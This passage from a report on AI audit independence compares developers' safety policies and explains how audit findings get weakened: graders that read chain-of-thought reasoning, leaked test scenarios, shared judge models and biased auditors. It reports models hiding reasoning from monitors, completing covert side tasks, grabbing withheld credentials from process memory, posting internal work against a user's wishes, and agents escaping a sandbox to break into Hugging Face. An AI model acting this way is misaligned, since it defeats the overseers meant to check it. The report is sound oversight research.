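Norman, Rose and Rose (2010) tested whether internal auditors speak more freely to a board's audit committee than to management. In the experiment, 172 experienced internal auditors assessed the risk of fraud and reported to one or the other. The level of risk also varied.

The results contradicted the usual advice. Auditors saw more personal threat in reporting a high risk to the audit committee than to management, so they gave lower assessments of fraud risk when they reported to the committee.

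The experiment used a hypothetical case about fraud, not AI models, but it compared the two reporting lines directly, which can't be done from organization charts and company policies. One plausible explanation for the result is that an unfavorable report to the committee embarrasses managers the auditor still has to work with.

If so, Larkfield's second route could backfire if the committee receives the auditors' findings but leaves their pay and promotion to the managers they criticize. The committee should probably take over those decisions. It could also ask for every audit report, favorable or not, so that sending one is routine. The experiment didn't test either remedy.

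Roussy (2013) interviewed internal auditors in Quebec's public sector. Under governance rules, they were supposed to be watchdogs for the audit committee, but they mostly described themselves as helpers and protectors of the organization's top manager. The interviews suggest that a new reporting line won't necessarily change whom auditors think they work for. However, interviews can't establish how often loyalty to the top manager changed a finding, and public bodies differ from AI companies.

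### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under version 3.4, which took effect in July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) together make the final decisions on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the development or deployment plans that depend on it.

The RSO also oversees how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources, and makes judgment calls about its meaning. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, took over the post from Sam McCandlish in 2024, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Updates Its Responsible Scaling Policy With New Danger Thresholds*. The July 2026 policy doesn't name the current holder. If the chief science officer still holds the post, adverse findings go partly to someone who is also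 responsible for research, as in Larkfield's first route.

An auditor's objection can reach the board through the Risk Reports that Anthropic publishes on its models every three to six months. Internal experts draft each report, and colleagues look for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the RSO receive the report with this feedback. After approving it, they must promptly send their decision, the report and the feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body described below.

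This lets the auditors' feedback reach the directors, but usually only after the executives have decided. Anthropic also doesn't publish a Risk Report with each new model, so a model could be in use for months before the next report reaches the board.

The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report themselves only when "marginal risk" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that a model adds relatively little danger because other developers' models pose similar risks anyway. The requirement therefore depends on the executives' reasoning, not on how serious the finding is. If they judged a serious fault tolerable without comparing the model to its competitors, this rule wouldn't require the board's approval.

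Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, suggest that Anthropic could require board approval before deploying any model above a certain capability level. They think this would increase accountability and take relatively little effort. They were writing about the February 2026 version of the policy, and version 3.4 still has no such requirement.

### Whether a finding should stop a release automatically

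Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy went further, committing the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Williams and Freund note that an escape clause allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if competitors weren't meeting similar standards.

With an automatic stop, no executive has to agree with the auditors, which seems to give them the most power, but everyone who wants the release also has a reason to dispute their finding. Anthropic argued that its old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund largely accept Anthropic's reasons for changing the policy, but they think the change makes the company more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks.

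The firewall matters more when an adverse audit finding automatically blocks a release, because changing the finding becomes the easiest way to get the release through. If executives can accept the finding and release the model anyway, auditors will find it easier to report honestly, but their report may have less effect.

Anthropic still promises delays in some circumstances. One applies if it has, or will soon have, a model that could automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. That delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or no longer believed it had a significant lead. In other cases it says it would "strongly consider" pausing. An auditor can cite these promises, but the company's leaders decide whether the conditions apply.

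### Staff reports of non-compliance

Anthropic staff who think the company has broken its scaling policy can report it anonymously or under their own names. They can choose among several recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a director.

Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly and to protect people from retaliation for reporting. It must update the board every quarter on all such reports, including those it couldn't substantiate. If it confirms a report that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly, and it may tell the public. In March 2026, Anthropic (2026) published updated reporting rules that added more channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

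These rules let an auditor go around an obstructive manager, but only for certain kinds of complaint. AIWI, which analysed the reporting policy, points out that it covers suspected breaches of the scaling policy and leaves other misconduct to separate policies. A disagreement about evidence may not be a breach. If Larkfield's head of research worked at a company with these rules, she could drop the four scenarios without violating any written procedure, and the lead auditor would have little to report.

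Anthropic also has to share the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, which makes it harder for executives to give the public a misleading summary without anyone noticing. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance received the unredacted version. They now receive one with minimal redactions. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so 200 is about 4% of them.

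Anthropic says it won't use non-disparagement agreements to keep current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. That removes one obstacle to speaking out, but the scaling policy doesn't give auditors a right to publish their findings.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in Anthropic. Version 3.2 of the scaling policy, from April 2026, gave the Trust the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. It also requires Anthropic to brief the Trust regularly.

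These changes mainly give the Trust better access to information. A trustee who doubts the executives' account can now ask for a second opinion from someone the executives didn't choose alone. None of the three changes lets the Trust block a release, although it can still withhold its approval when a decision depends heavily on marginal risk.

The Trust's larger power is over the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company's planned stock market listing, says the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. When Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, joined the board, Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors had become a majority. The Trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes.

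To stop a release this way, the Trust would have to persuade its directors or replace them, and they would then have to overrule the chief executive. The Trust's influence over its directors could affect how the company treats risk over several years, but it would be a slow way to respond to a finding made four days before a launch.

After the listing, a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. thezvi argues that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust, and that the Trust looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body.

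Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee made up of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). An auditor's reporting line could naturally end at such a committee, but the scaling policy refers only to the board as a whole.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework separates advice from decisions. A Safety Advisory Group of senior safety staff reviews test results and safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether to accept it. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

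When OpenAI made the committee independent of management in September 2024, it said the committee could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. Formally, this is closer to Larkfield's second route than anything in Anthropic's scaling policy. But OpenAI also said that company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests. If the committee hears only from those leaders, it may not know when to delay a release.

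Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires the appropriate governance body to find the safety case adequate before general release of a model that reaches a critical capability level. Someone other than the training team can therefore hold up a launch, but the governance councils Google named in early 2025 were part of the company rather than committees of Alphabet's board.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, leaves the decision to senior leaders. It commits the company to withhold a model it rates "high" risk and to stop developing one it rates "critical", until it can reduce the risk. xAI's Risk Management Framework, from August 2025, refers to "risk owners" responsible for dealing with particular risks.

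The table compares these documents. Companies revise them often (Anthropic changed its policy four times between April and July 2026), so the 2024 and 2025 texts may not match what the other companies do now.

| Developer | Hearing by the board | Escalation without permission | Power to delay a release | Appointment, pay and dismissal of auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | Board and Trust receive internal feedback after the executives decide | Staff can report breaches of the scaling policy, anonymously if they wish | Chief executive and RSO; board and Trust must also approve if marginal risk plays a major role | Not specified |
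| OpenAI (2024–2025) | Executives brief the board's safety committee | Staff can raise concerns under a separate policy | Chief executive decides; the committee can delay and the board can reverse | Leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group; auditors' pay not specified |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Not specified; findings go to internal councils | Not specified | The appropriate governance body must accept the safety case | Not specified |
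| Meta (2025) | Not specified | Not specified | Senior leaders | Not specified |
| xAI (2025) | Not specified | Protection for staff who warn government agencies of imminent threats | Not assigned to auditors | Not specified |

None of these documents gives a board committee control over the appointment, pay and dismissal of the people who test models. A company might have such an arrangement without publishing it. If a company has no such arrangement, the study by Norman and colleagues gives some reason to worry that its auditors will soften what they tell the board.

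### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was permitted to do. This is good evidence that even a company under commercial pressure can halt the release of a flagship product after internal testing.

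The account is weaker evidence about OpenAI's reporting lines because it doesn't establish who made the decision. The chief executive might have accepted a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group against the release. The board's committee might have used its power to delay the release. Or executives might have withdrawn the model themselves before either group had to act.

If the executives stopped the release because they found the results alarming, a less cautious chief executive could release the next model given the same evidence. If the committee stopped it over their objections, the board can in practice block a release that executives want. OpenAI could help clarify which happened by publishing what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, when the committee first saw the test results, and who gave them to it.

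## Leaks through shared tools, data and AI models

A good reporting line keeps managers from changing an audit finding, but it doesn't help if the finding was wrong from the start. Larkfield's training and audit teams could have separate heads, separate budgets and a written rule against sharing tests. The barrier between them can still fail, without anyone breaking a rule, if they run the same software, store files in the same cloud account and use the same AI model to score answers.

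### How Anthropic's graders received the model's reasoning

The best-documented failure involves the chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that this reasoning is useful to auditors because it may contain things that training rewards a model for keeping out of its answers, such as an intent to misbehave. An automated monitor can read the reasoning and flag suspicious passages, but Baker and colleagues found that a model can learn to hide such passages if training penalizes them.

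Anthropic aims to keep chains of thought away from its graders. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed that a technical error had let reward code, the software that calculates scores during training, receive Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, each of which is one attempt at a task. These episodes involved using a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

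The 8% figure measures how often reward code received the reasoning, not how much the reasoning changed the score. Suppose one of Larkfield's tasks is to complete a spreadsheet. If the reward code only compares the total with the right answer, the exposure does no harm. But the grader might be an AI model that reads everything it receives. If the reasoning includes "I can't find the March figures, so I'll make some up", the grader may lower the score. The model being trained then scores higher if it invents the figures without saying so in its reasoning, and the auditors' monitor has less evidence to find.

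At Anthropic, the reward code that received the reasoning sometimes included preference models (another name for reward models), so some of the exposure could have put training pressure on the reasoning.

The error exposed a source of evidence that auditors use. No audit file leaked, and the training team learned nothing about the auditors' prompts, so a log of who had opened the audit folder would not have revealed the error.

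Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed the model's reasoning, but thinks it plausibly had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it wrote long chains of thought, compared with about 0% for previous models. This is weak evidence that the error did damage, because Mythos Preview was also much more capable than Opus 4.6, which had the same error in its training.

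In a more reassuring test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model's performance did not drop, which suggests that it wasn't hiding a code in the wording. But the test can't detect reasoning that the model didn't write down.

Anthropic concluded that there was a low risk that training had spoiled its alignment evaluations. But it acknowledged that the errors it found in training, monitoring, evaluation and security while developing Mythos Preview showed that its work was not rigorous enough for more capable models.

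### Why the error went unnoticed

Anthropic's description of the error doesn't explain how the company found it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that it went unnoticed for a long time, and counts it as at least the second independent incident of its kind. (CoT is short for chain of thought.)

A separate, earlier error had exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after noticing that error. The reasoning of an older model, Claude Opus 4, had also reached its graders, apparently because Anthropic hadn't made clear whether it wanted to prevent this. A software check would not have solved that problem, because someone first has to decide what it should block.

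Redwood's explanation for why the mistake recurred, which it labels speculation, is that many groups may build training environments (tasks together with their tools and scoring) in parallel. Any of these environments could pass the reasoning to a grader by mistake, and perhaps nobody was responsible for checking them all.

Redwood thinks the immediate harm is limited, partly because Anthropic's safety claims didn't rely much on the chain of thought. It also doubts that these accidents are the main reason Claude models seem to reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. Claude sometimes thinks in the answer itself, which training scores, and the habits it learns there may carry over to its reasoning. Redwood is mainly concerned that the same carelessness could be catastrophic with a more dangerous model.

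### The same mistake at OpenAI

In that article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping chains of thought out of its training signal. OpenAI later discovered that it had made the same mistake. It built a system to detect graders with access to chains of thought, ran it on past training runs, and found several affected models, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. For one of them, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader was used on 1.5% of training attempts.

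OpenAI tried to measure the damage and found that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. It also tracked monitorability, which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as deception. Monitorability stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and again saw no effect on monitorability.

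Redwood Research judged that these results removed about 80% of its extra concern about deploying the models. The remaining concern is about effects too rare or small for the tests to detect. If a model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts and got a lower score each time, it might learn to stop mentioning the goal while its general monitorability score stayed the same. Redwood estimated about a 3% chance that training had suppressed such statements or something similarly worrying.

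The comparison of graders also had limited precision. Redwood notes that two graders without access to the reasoning could plausibly disagree 3% of the time just because their instructions differ slightly. If access to the reasoning changed 1% of scores, that effect could be indistinguishable from this variation.

The two companies' experiences suggest that preventing exposure is much easier than proving afterwards that it did no harm. OpenAI had the affected graders and the training records, and could repeat a training run, yet it still couldn't rule out a rare but important effect.

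### Audit material in training data

Data can cross the barrier even when the training code works correctly. Larkfield's auditors might publish a paper with 20 sample scenarios so that other researchers can check their methods. A web crawler copies the paper, and a year later the scenarios are part of the training data for Larkfield's next model. That model might learn how to answer them, or only to recognize the style of Larkfield's tests.

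Anthropic limits what it publishes because of this risk. Petri, its open-source auditing tool, has a similar basic design to its internal audit, but the company withholds some details of the internal version so that its scenarios don't leak into future training data. For much the same reason, it removed details of weaknesses in its monitoring from the public risk update. The drawback of this secrecy is that outsiders have less information to check the audit with.

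Anthropic estimated from Mythos Preview's internal activity that, in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural audit, the model privately considered whether it was in a test. A model can also guess this from an unrealistic detail, so the estimate doesn't show that the scenarios had leaked. But a model that considers whether it is in a test could recognise one by its general style, so a leak of that style could matter as much as a leak of the exact prompts.

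When an Anthropic alignment test uses a fixed public dataset, Anthropic keeps that dataset out of training with a canary string, which works like the random string that Larkfield's auditors put in their test files. A filter drops any training document that contains the string. This takes few resources and rarely removes anything by mistake.

Larkfield's own search could miss copies and paraphrases, and automated processing can also separate a scenario from its string. A program might split a long file into pieces and leave the string in only one of them, and an AI model that rewrites documents into new training examples would probably drop the string. Larkfield could also search for long runs of words that match its audit files, which would catch direct copies that have lost the string. A filter that compares meaning would catch some paraphrases, but it would also remove documents that only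 share a subject with the audit files.

### Habits that pass from one model to the next

A text filter can't remove a habit that a model picks up from an older one. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from previous Claude models' transcripts. Those models had learned from earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A later model could inherit a tendency to leave things out of its reasoning, even if its own graders never received that reasoning.

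Filtering can add to the problem. Besides the technical error, Anthropic reports one other exception to its rule against training on the chain of thought. It filtered some of the transcripts from earlier models using filters that had access to the reasoning. Suppose Larkfield did the same and discarded every transcript in which the model admitted to cheating. This would remove some bad examples, but any cheating left in the next model's training data would come without an admission.

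The two teams can also draw on the same incidents without sharing any files. When early versions of Mythos Preview took reckless actions inside Anthropic, such as getting around access restrictions, the company added training environments to discourage this behaviour. Its auditors also based some scenarios on real sessions in which Claude models had behaved this way. Anthropic acknowledges that this biases the results, because a new model that behaved just as badly, but in different situations, would look safer than it was.

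To reduce such overlap, Anthropic divides its material into three parts when it repairs a fault. The first, an outer layer of audits and monitoring, reveals the problem and is not used in the repair. The second is a simple test that staff build to recreate the problem and compare possible fixes. The third is the training data for the fix, which comes from a source that resembles neither of the others. The company developed the new environments for Mythos Preview without repeatedly checking them against any evaluation. This makes it less likely that the model only learned to pass the evaluations, although the people who design the fix still know which fault the auditors found.

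### One AI model as grader and judge

Anthropic uses its own models at almost every stage of this work. Staff use Mythos Preview heavily for coding and data generation, and the company used Claude models extensively as graders, monitors and scorers while training and evaluating Mythos Preview. If the grader and the auditors' judge share a fault, both can miss the same bad behaviour.

An average detection rate can hide this problem. Suppose Larkfield's model gives 1,000 deceptive answers during training. The grader catches 900 of them, and training eliminates those kinds of lies. The finished model still tells the kinds of lies found in the 100 answers the grader missed. The auditors use a judge that also catches 90% of ordinary lies. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the grader's, it will catch about 90 of those 100. But if the judge is the same model as the grader and has similar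 instructions, it may miss nearly all of them. Its 90% rate would then be accurate for lies in general but far too high for the kinds that remain after training.

Anthropic found an example of this overlap when it tested the system that monitors training for reward hacking. The system detected about 90% of the realistic hacks in the test. One hack it did not reliably detect was a wrong answer stated so confidently that a grader model accepted it. The grader and the monitor therefore had the same weakness, whether or not they used the same underlying model.

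The monitor missed another hack because it read a training prompt that permitted the hack. Anthropic sometimes uses such prompts, called inoculation prompts, to describe a behaviour as permissible during training so that the model is less likely to learn broader bad habits from it.

Switching to a different model helps only if that model makes different mistakes. The image classifiers that Mania and colleagues compared tended to make the same mistakes. The same may not be true of language models that judge deception, but the result is a reason for Larkfield to measure how much two models' mistakes overlap instead of assuming they are independent because they have different names.

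### When a model audits itself

Anthropic has compared a model's audit of itself with an audit by an older model. In its automated behavioural audit, an investigator model sets up scenarios and talks to the model under test, and a judge model scores the results. Anthropic had previously always used an older model as the investigator, to reduce the risk that a model would grade its own output too favourably.

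Mythos Preview was much better than older models at drawing out surprising and concerning behaviour. Anthropic therefore ran two versions of the audit, one with Opus 4.6 as investigator and judge, and one with Mythos Preview investigating and judging itself. The detailed findings differed, but the overall comparisons between models did not. Neither version rated Mythos Preview as significantly worse than an earlier model on any measure where the other rated it as significantly better.

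This is good evidence that Mythos Preview is not strongly biased in its own favour. It is weaker evidence that the two judges don't share a blind spot, because both are Claude models and the newer one was trained partly on older models' transcripts. If both miss the same kind of deception, their scores will still agree.

A judge might also deliberately cover for another model. Anthropic considers this unlikely. In small tests, it gave a model acting as a monitor the chance to overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself, and found nothing concerning. But these tests relied largely on Opus 4.6 for grading, and Anthropic says the scenarios were probably not very realistic.

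Its stronger evidence comes from researchers who spent tens of hours reading transcripts from key settings. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts by random sampling, text searches and other methods that didn't depend on a model's scores. They found few important misses and no warning signs of deliberate tampering. Such a review is better at finding common errors than rare ones. If Larkfield's staff read 300 random transcripts and found no mistakes by the judge, they could say with 95% confidence only that it makes mistakes on less than about 1% of transcripts.

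### Separate code, credentials and machines

The simplest control is to give the audit team its own code repository, storage and login credentials. Anthropic says that none of the alignment assessments of Mythos Preview, except its review of behaviour during training, used the same tooling, prompts or detailed scenario designs as the training. Such separation protects the tests but could not have prevented the chain-of-thought error, which happened entirely on the training side.

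AI agents make separate credentials harder to enforce. If both of Larkfield's teams use the same coding agent and it keeps files or notes from earlier sessions, it could carry an audit scenario into the training code while trying to help. An agent may also find a way around access controls. Early versions of Mythos Preview searched for credentials, and in several cases inspected the memory of running programs to obtain ones that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to complete its assigned tasks rather than pursuing a hidden goal, but an audit file would be equally exposed in either case.

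Larkfield should therefore run the two teams' agents on separate machines, with no shared memory or credentials, instead of under separate accounts on one machine. It would also need to restrict what the agents can publish. An early version of Mythos Preview posted internal technical work on a public web page against the user's wishes, and a crawler could later collect such a page as training data.

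### Checking what reaches a grader

A company can also test whether a grader receives something it shouldn't. Redwood Research suggests having someone read 100 random samples of the exact input to the reward code. If 8% of episodes contain the chain of thought, the chance that none of the 100 samples shows it is about one in 4,000. Redwood estimates that noticing the problem in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for catching faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up. These are an outsider's estimates, but even if they are several times too low, the effort would be small for a company of Anthropic's size.

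Random sampling is much less effective for rare errors. If only 0.01% of episodes are affected, 100 samples have about a 1% chance of including one, and Larkfield would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance. Because the larger error at Anthropic was confined to particular kinds of task, checking every environment makes more sense than sampling from the whole training run.

Before using an environment, Larkfield could run a trial episode in it and insert a random string into the model's reasoning. If the string appeared in the grader's input, the software would not start training. This check would catch a faulty environment even if the training run rarely uses it, as long as the trial follows the same path as real training. It would miss a program that summarizes the reasoning before passing it on.

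Another of Redwood's suggestions could catch that case. The tester changes only the chain of thought in an episode and checks whether the score changes. If it does, the reasoning is reaching the grader in some form. AI graders can give slightly different scores to identical input, so the tester has to repeat the comparison to tell a real effect from that variation. A very small effect could still go undetected, as one might have in OpenAI's investigation.

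None of these checks would help with reasoning that the model writes in its answer, since the grader has to read the answer.

### Testing the barrier and choosing the judge

Larkfield should also test whether audit material can reach the training team. Someone outside both teams could write a decoy scenario about an invented shipping company with an unusual name, put it in the audit storage, and then try to retrieve it with a trainer's account and a trainer's coding agent. After the next training run, the tester could ask the new model about the company. The file has leaked if the model gives the invented details, but it may have leaked even if the model can't, because models don't retain everything in their training data.

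A company can also track monitorability from one model to the next. OpenAI has published datasets and code for this, and has added results for several older models to those models' system cards. A sudden drop would be a reason to search the training records for a leak. A steady score is less informative because, as Redwood points out, a model could stop mentioning one rare but important thing without affecting the average.

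For the audit itself, Larkfield could use its newest model as the investigator, the role where skill matters most, and another developer's model as the judge. It would need a secure way to run the outside model, since the transcripts contain the audit scenarios. It should then test the judge on lies that Larkfield's own grader missed. Staff could collect these by reading random training transcripts. If the judge catches 90% of ordinary lies but only 30% of the ones the grader missed, the auditors should use the 30% figure to estimate how much deception the audit might have missed.

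## Shared pay, deadlines and career prospects

A well-chosen judge gives Larkfield's auditors better figures, but someone still has to decide whether a figure is bad enough to delay a launch. Even if the lead auditor can read every training record and reports to a committee of the board, she may still lean towards a favourable verdict because she owns shares in the company, the launch is on Friday, and she has worked alongside the trainers for three years.

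### What an auditor gains from a launch

Suppose an internal auditor owns $2 million of the developer's shares and expects a model's launch to raise their price by 5%. A favourable verdict on the model could then be worth $100,000 to her, whoever decides her salary.

A fixed release date can distort the lead auditor's verdict even if she owns no shares. Suppose the model gets around permission checks 5% of the time, and Larkfield's limit is 2%. She reports a breach only if a model exactly at the limit would have less than a 5% chance of doing at least as badly. With 200 scenarios, she has about a 79% chance of reporting this model. If the training team delivers it late and she has time for only 50 scenarios, the chance falls to about 24%. Larkfield can instead require her to show that the model is within the limit, so that a short audit delays the release instead of making it easier.

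Her career prospects also give her a reason to favour the launch. Larkfield has 150 trainers and only 20 auditors, so most of the senior jobs she might want next are on the training side, and the people who hire for those jobs are on the team whose model she is judging.

Loyalty can also bias auditors. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) examines the outside accountants who audit companies' books. It cites research in which even a superficial tie to one side of a dispute led people to read ambiguous information in that side's favour. It also cites several studies in which the quality of auditors' decisions declined the longer they worked with a client.

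### Deliberate pressure and unconscious bias

If the head of research tells the lead auditor to change a result or lose a promotion, both of them know what is happening. The threat may leave a record in an email, and fear of punishment may deter it. Moore and colleagues argue that this kind of corruption is probably the exception, and that most professionals don't notice the pressures that gradually slant their conclusions. They call this process moral seduction. It is one way an auditor can be captured, meaning that her judgement comes to match the interests of the people she checks.

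Part of the explanation is selective scrutiny, people's tendency to accept evidence for the conclusion they want and look harder for flaws in the rest. Suppose Larkfield allows a model to lie in at most 5% of scenarios, and an automated judge records 12 lies in 200. Four of the 12 are false alarms, but the judge also missed four real lies among the 188 passes, so the true rate is 6%. The lead auditor rereads only the 12 failures, removes the four false alarms, and reports a rate of 4%, so the model passes. Her corrections were all right, and she could honestly deny any bias. As with the disputed password scenarios, someone needed to review all 200 without knowing which ones had failed.

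Small concessions can also grow. Moore and colleagues describe an accountant who lets a borderline practice pass one year, then accepts something slightly worse the next year because objecting would call the first decision into question. By the fourth year, the accountant and the client are hiding their past practices together. They hypothesize that this is how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen came to approve the books of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. An auditor at an AI developer who excuses a result just above the limit could end up in the same position a few models later.

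Punishment does little to reduce a bias that nobody is aware of, and investigators won't find a memo admitting to it. Moore and colleagues therefore want to change the arrangements that create the conflict of interest.

Their theory draws heavily on psychology experiments, and they acknowledge that there was only indirect evidence that a client's power to hire and fire auditors lowers the quality of audits. *Ethical Dilemmas in Auditing* reports a test of the theory in which 80 experienced auditors judged a hypothetical case. The auditors were reluctant to warn investors because they feared that a warning would bankrupt the client, and the researchers concluded that this reluctance was unintentional. A hypothetical case is weak evidence for that conclusion, since it is hard to tell from the auditors' answers whether they were aware of their reluctance.

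### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The strongest causal evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors and each plant chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that moved a randomly chosen group of plants to a different system. The table lists the changes and their nearest equivalents at Larkfield.

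| | Old system | New system | Nearest equivalent at Larkfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | The plant chose its auditor | The researchers assigned auditors at random | The head of training has no say in who audits a model |
| Pay | The plant paid, at a price it negotiated | A central fund paid a fixed fee; in the second year, pay also depended on accuracy | The board sets auditors' pay, and no part of it depends on a launch |
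| Checking | Rarely any | Independent staff repeated a random sample of readings | Someone outside both teams repeats part of each audit |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke, when 59% did. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. The plants then cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between plants.

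Because the plants that changed systems were chosen at random, the new rules very likely caused the improvement. But the researchers introduced several changes together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. It also provides little evidence about moral seduction, since a cluster of readings just below a legal limit looks more like deliberate falsification than unconscious bias.

The direction of the result probably applies to salaried staff better than its size does. Gujarat's auditors competed for clients, and a strict one could lose the next contract to a lenient rival. Larkfield's auditors draw a salary whatever they find, so the pressure on them is slower and less direct. If most of their reports are already honest, there is also less room for improvement.

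Auditors' work is also harder to check at Larkfield. An engineer can measure a chimney's smoke again, and Larkfield can repeat a count of invented summaries, but it has no comparable way to check an auditor's judgement that a model has no hidden goal. The plants had a regulator to worry about once their reports became accurate, whereas Larkfield's trainers have less reason to respond to an honest report if the chief executive will release the model anyway.

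### Superalignment and the 2024 departures

Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment at an AI developer. The public evidence comes mostly from disputes, many at OpenAI, in which each side has an interest in having its own account believed.

In 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He complained that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI closed the team and said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research. Florida has since alleged in a lawsuit that only 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power went to the problem, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive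 claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*.

The Superalignment dispute is relevant because audits also need computing power. A company that gives its auditors enough for 50 scenarios instead of 200 weakens the audit as much as a tight deadline does. The Superalignment team did research and didn't audit releases, so the dispute is not evidence that anyone slanted a verdict.

Equity also affected what people could say after they left. Until that May, OpenAI had a policy of cancelling the equity of former employees who spoke out against it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Creates Oversight Board Featuring Sam Altman After Dissolving Safety Team* (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned that spring, said he had given up his equity to be free to criticize the company. An auditor under a similar policy would risk losing her equity if she published a critical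 finding, even after she had left.

In July 2024, OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, the head of the team that evaluated catastrophic risks from its models, to a job focused on AI reasoning. OpenAI said he would still work on core AI safety, according to CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. The article does not connect the move to an unwelcome finding, but the move shows that a company can change who leads its evaluations without dismissing anyone.

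### The dismissals of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR, an outside testing organization, investigate. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, was METR's technical point of contact.

About two months later, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on safety or alignment. Balesni had worked on alignment evaluations, and Wang had helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

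Korbak and Balesni linked their dismissals to their contacts with outside evaluators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. Balesni wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Both statements appear in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report carried by the Arizona station KJZZ.

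Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the three write that she had received the access for recruiting work and had asked the company to remove it. They say she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising concerns. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company says an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also cites a significant breach of trust beyond what their letter describes.

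The most detailed account is The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI was investigating a leak about the design of its models and suspected the three researchers of passing information to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Security staff examined their phones and found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages when chatting with him on Signal, a messaging app. OpenAI told the newspaper that it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the press.

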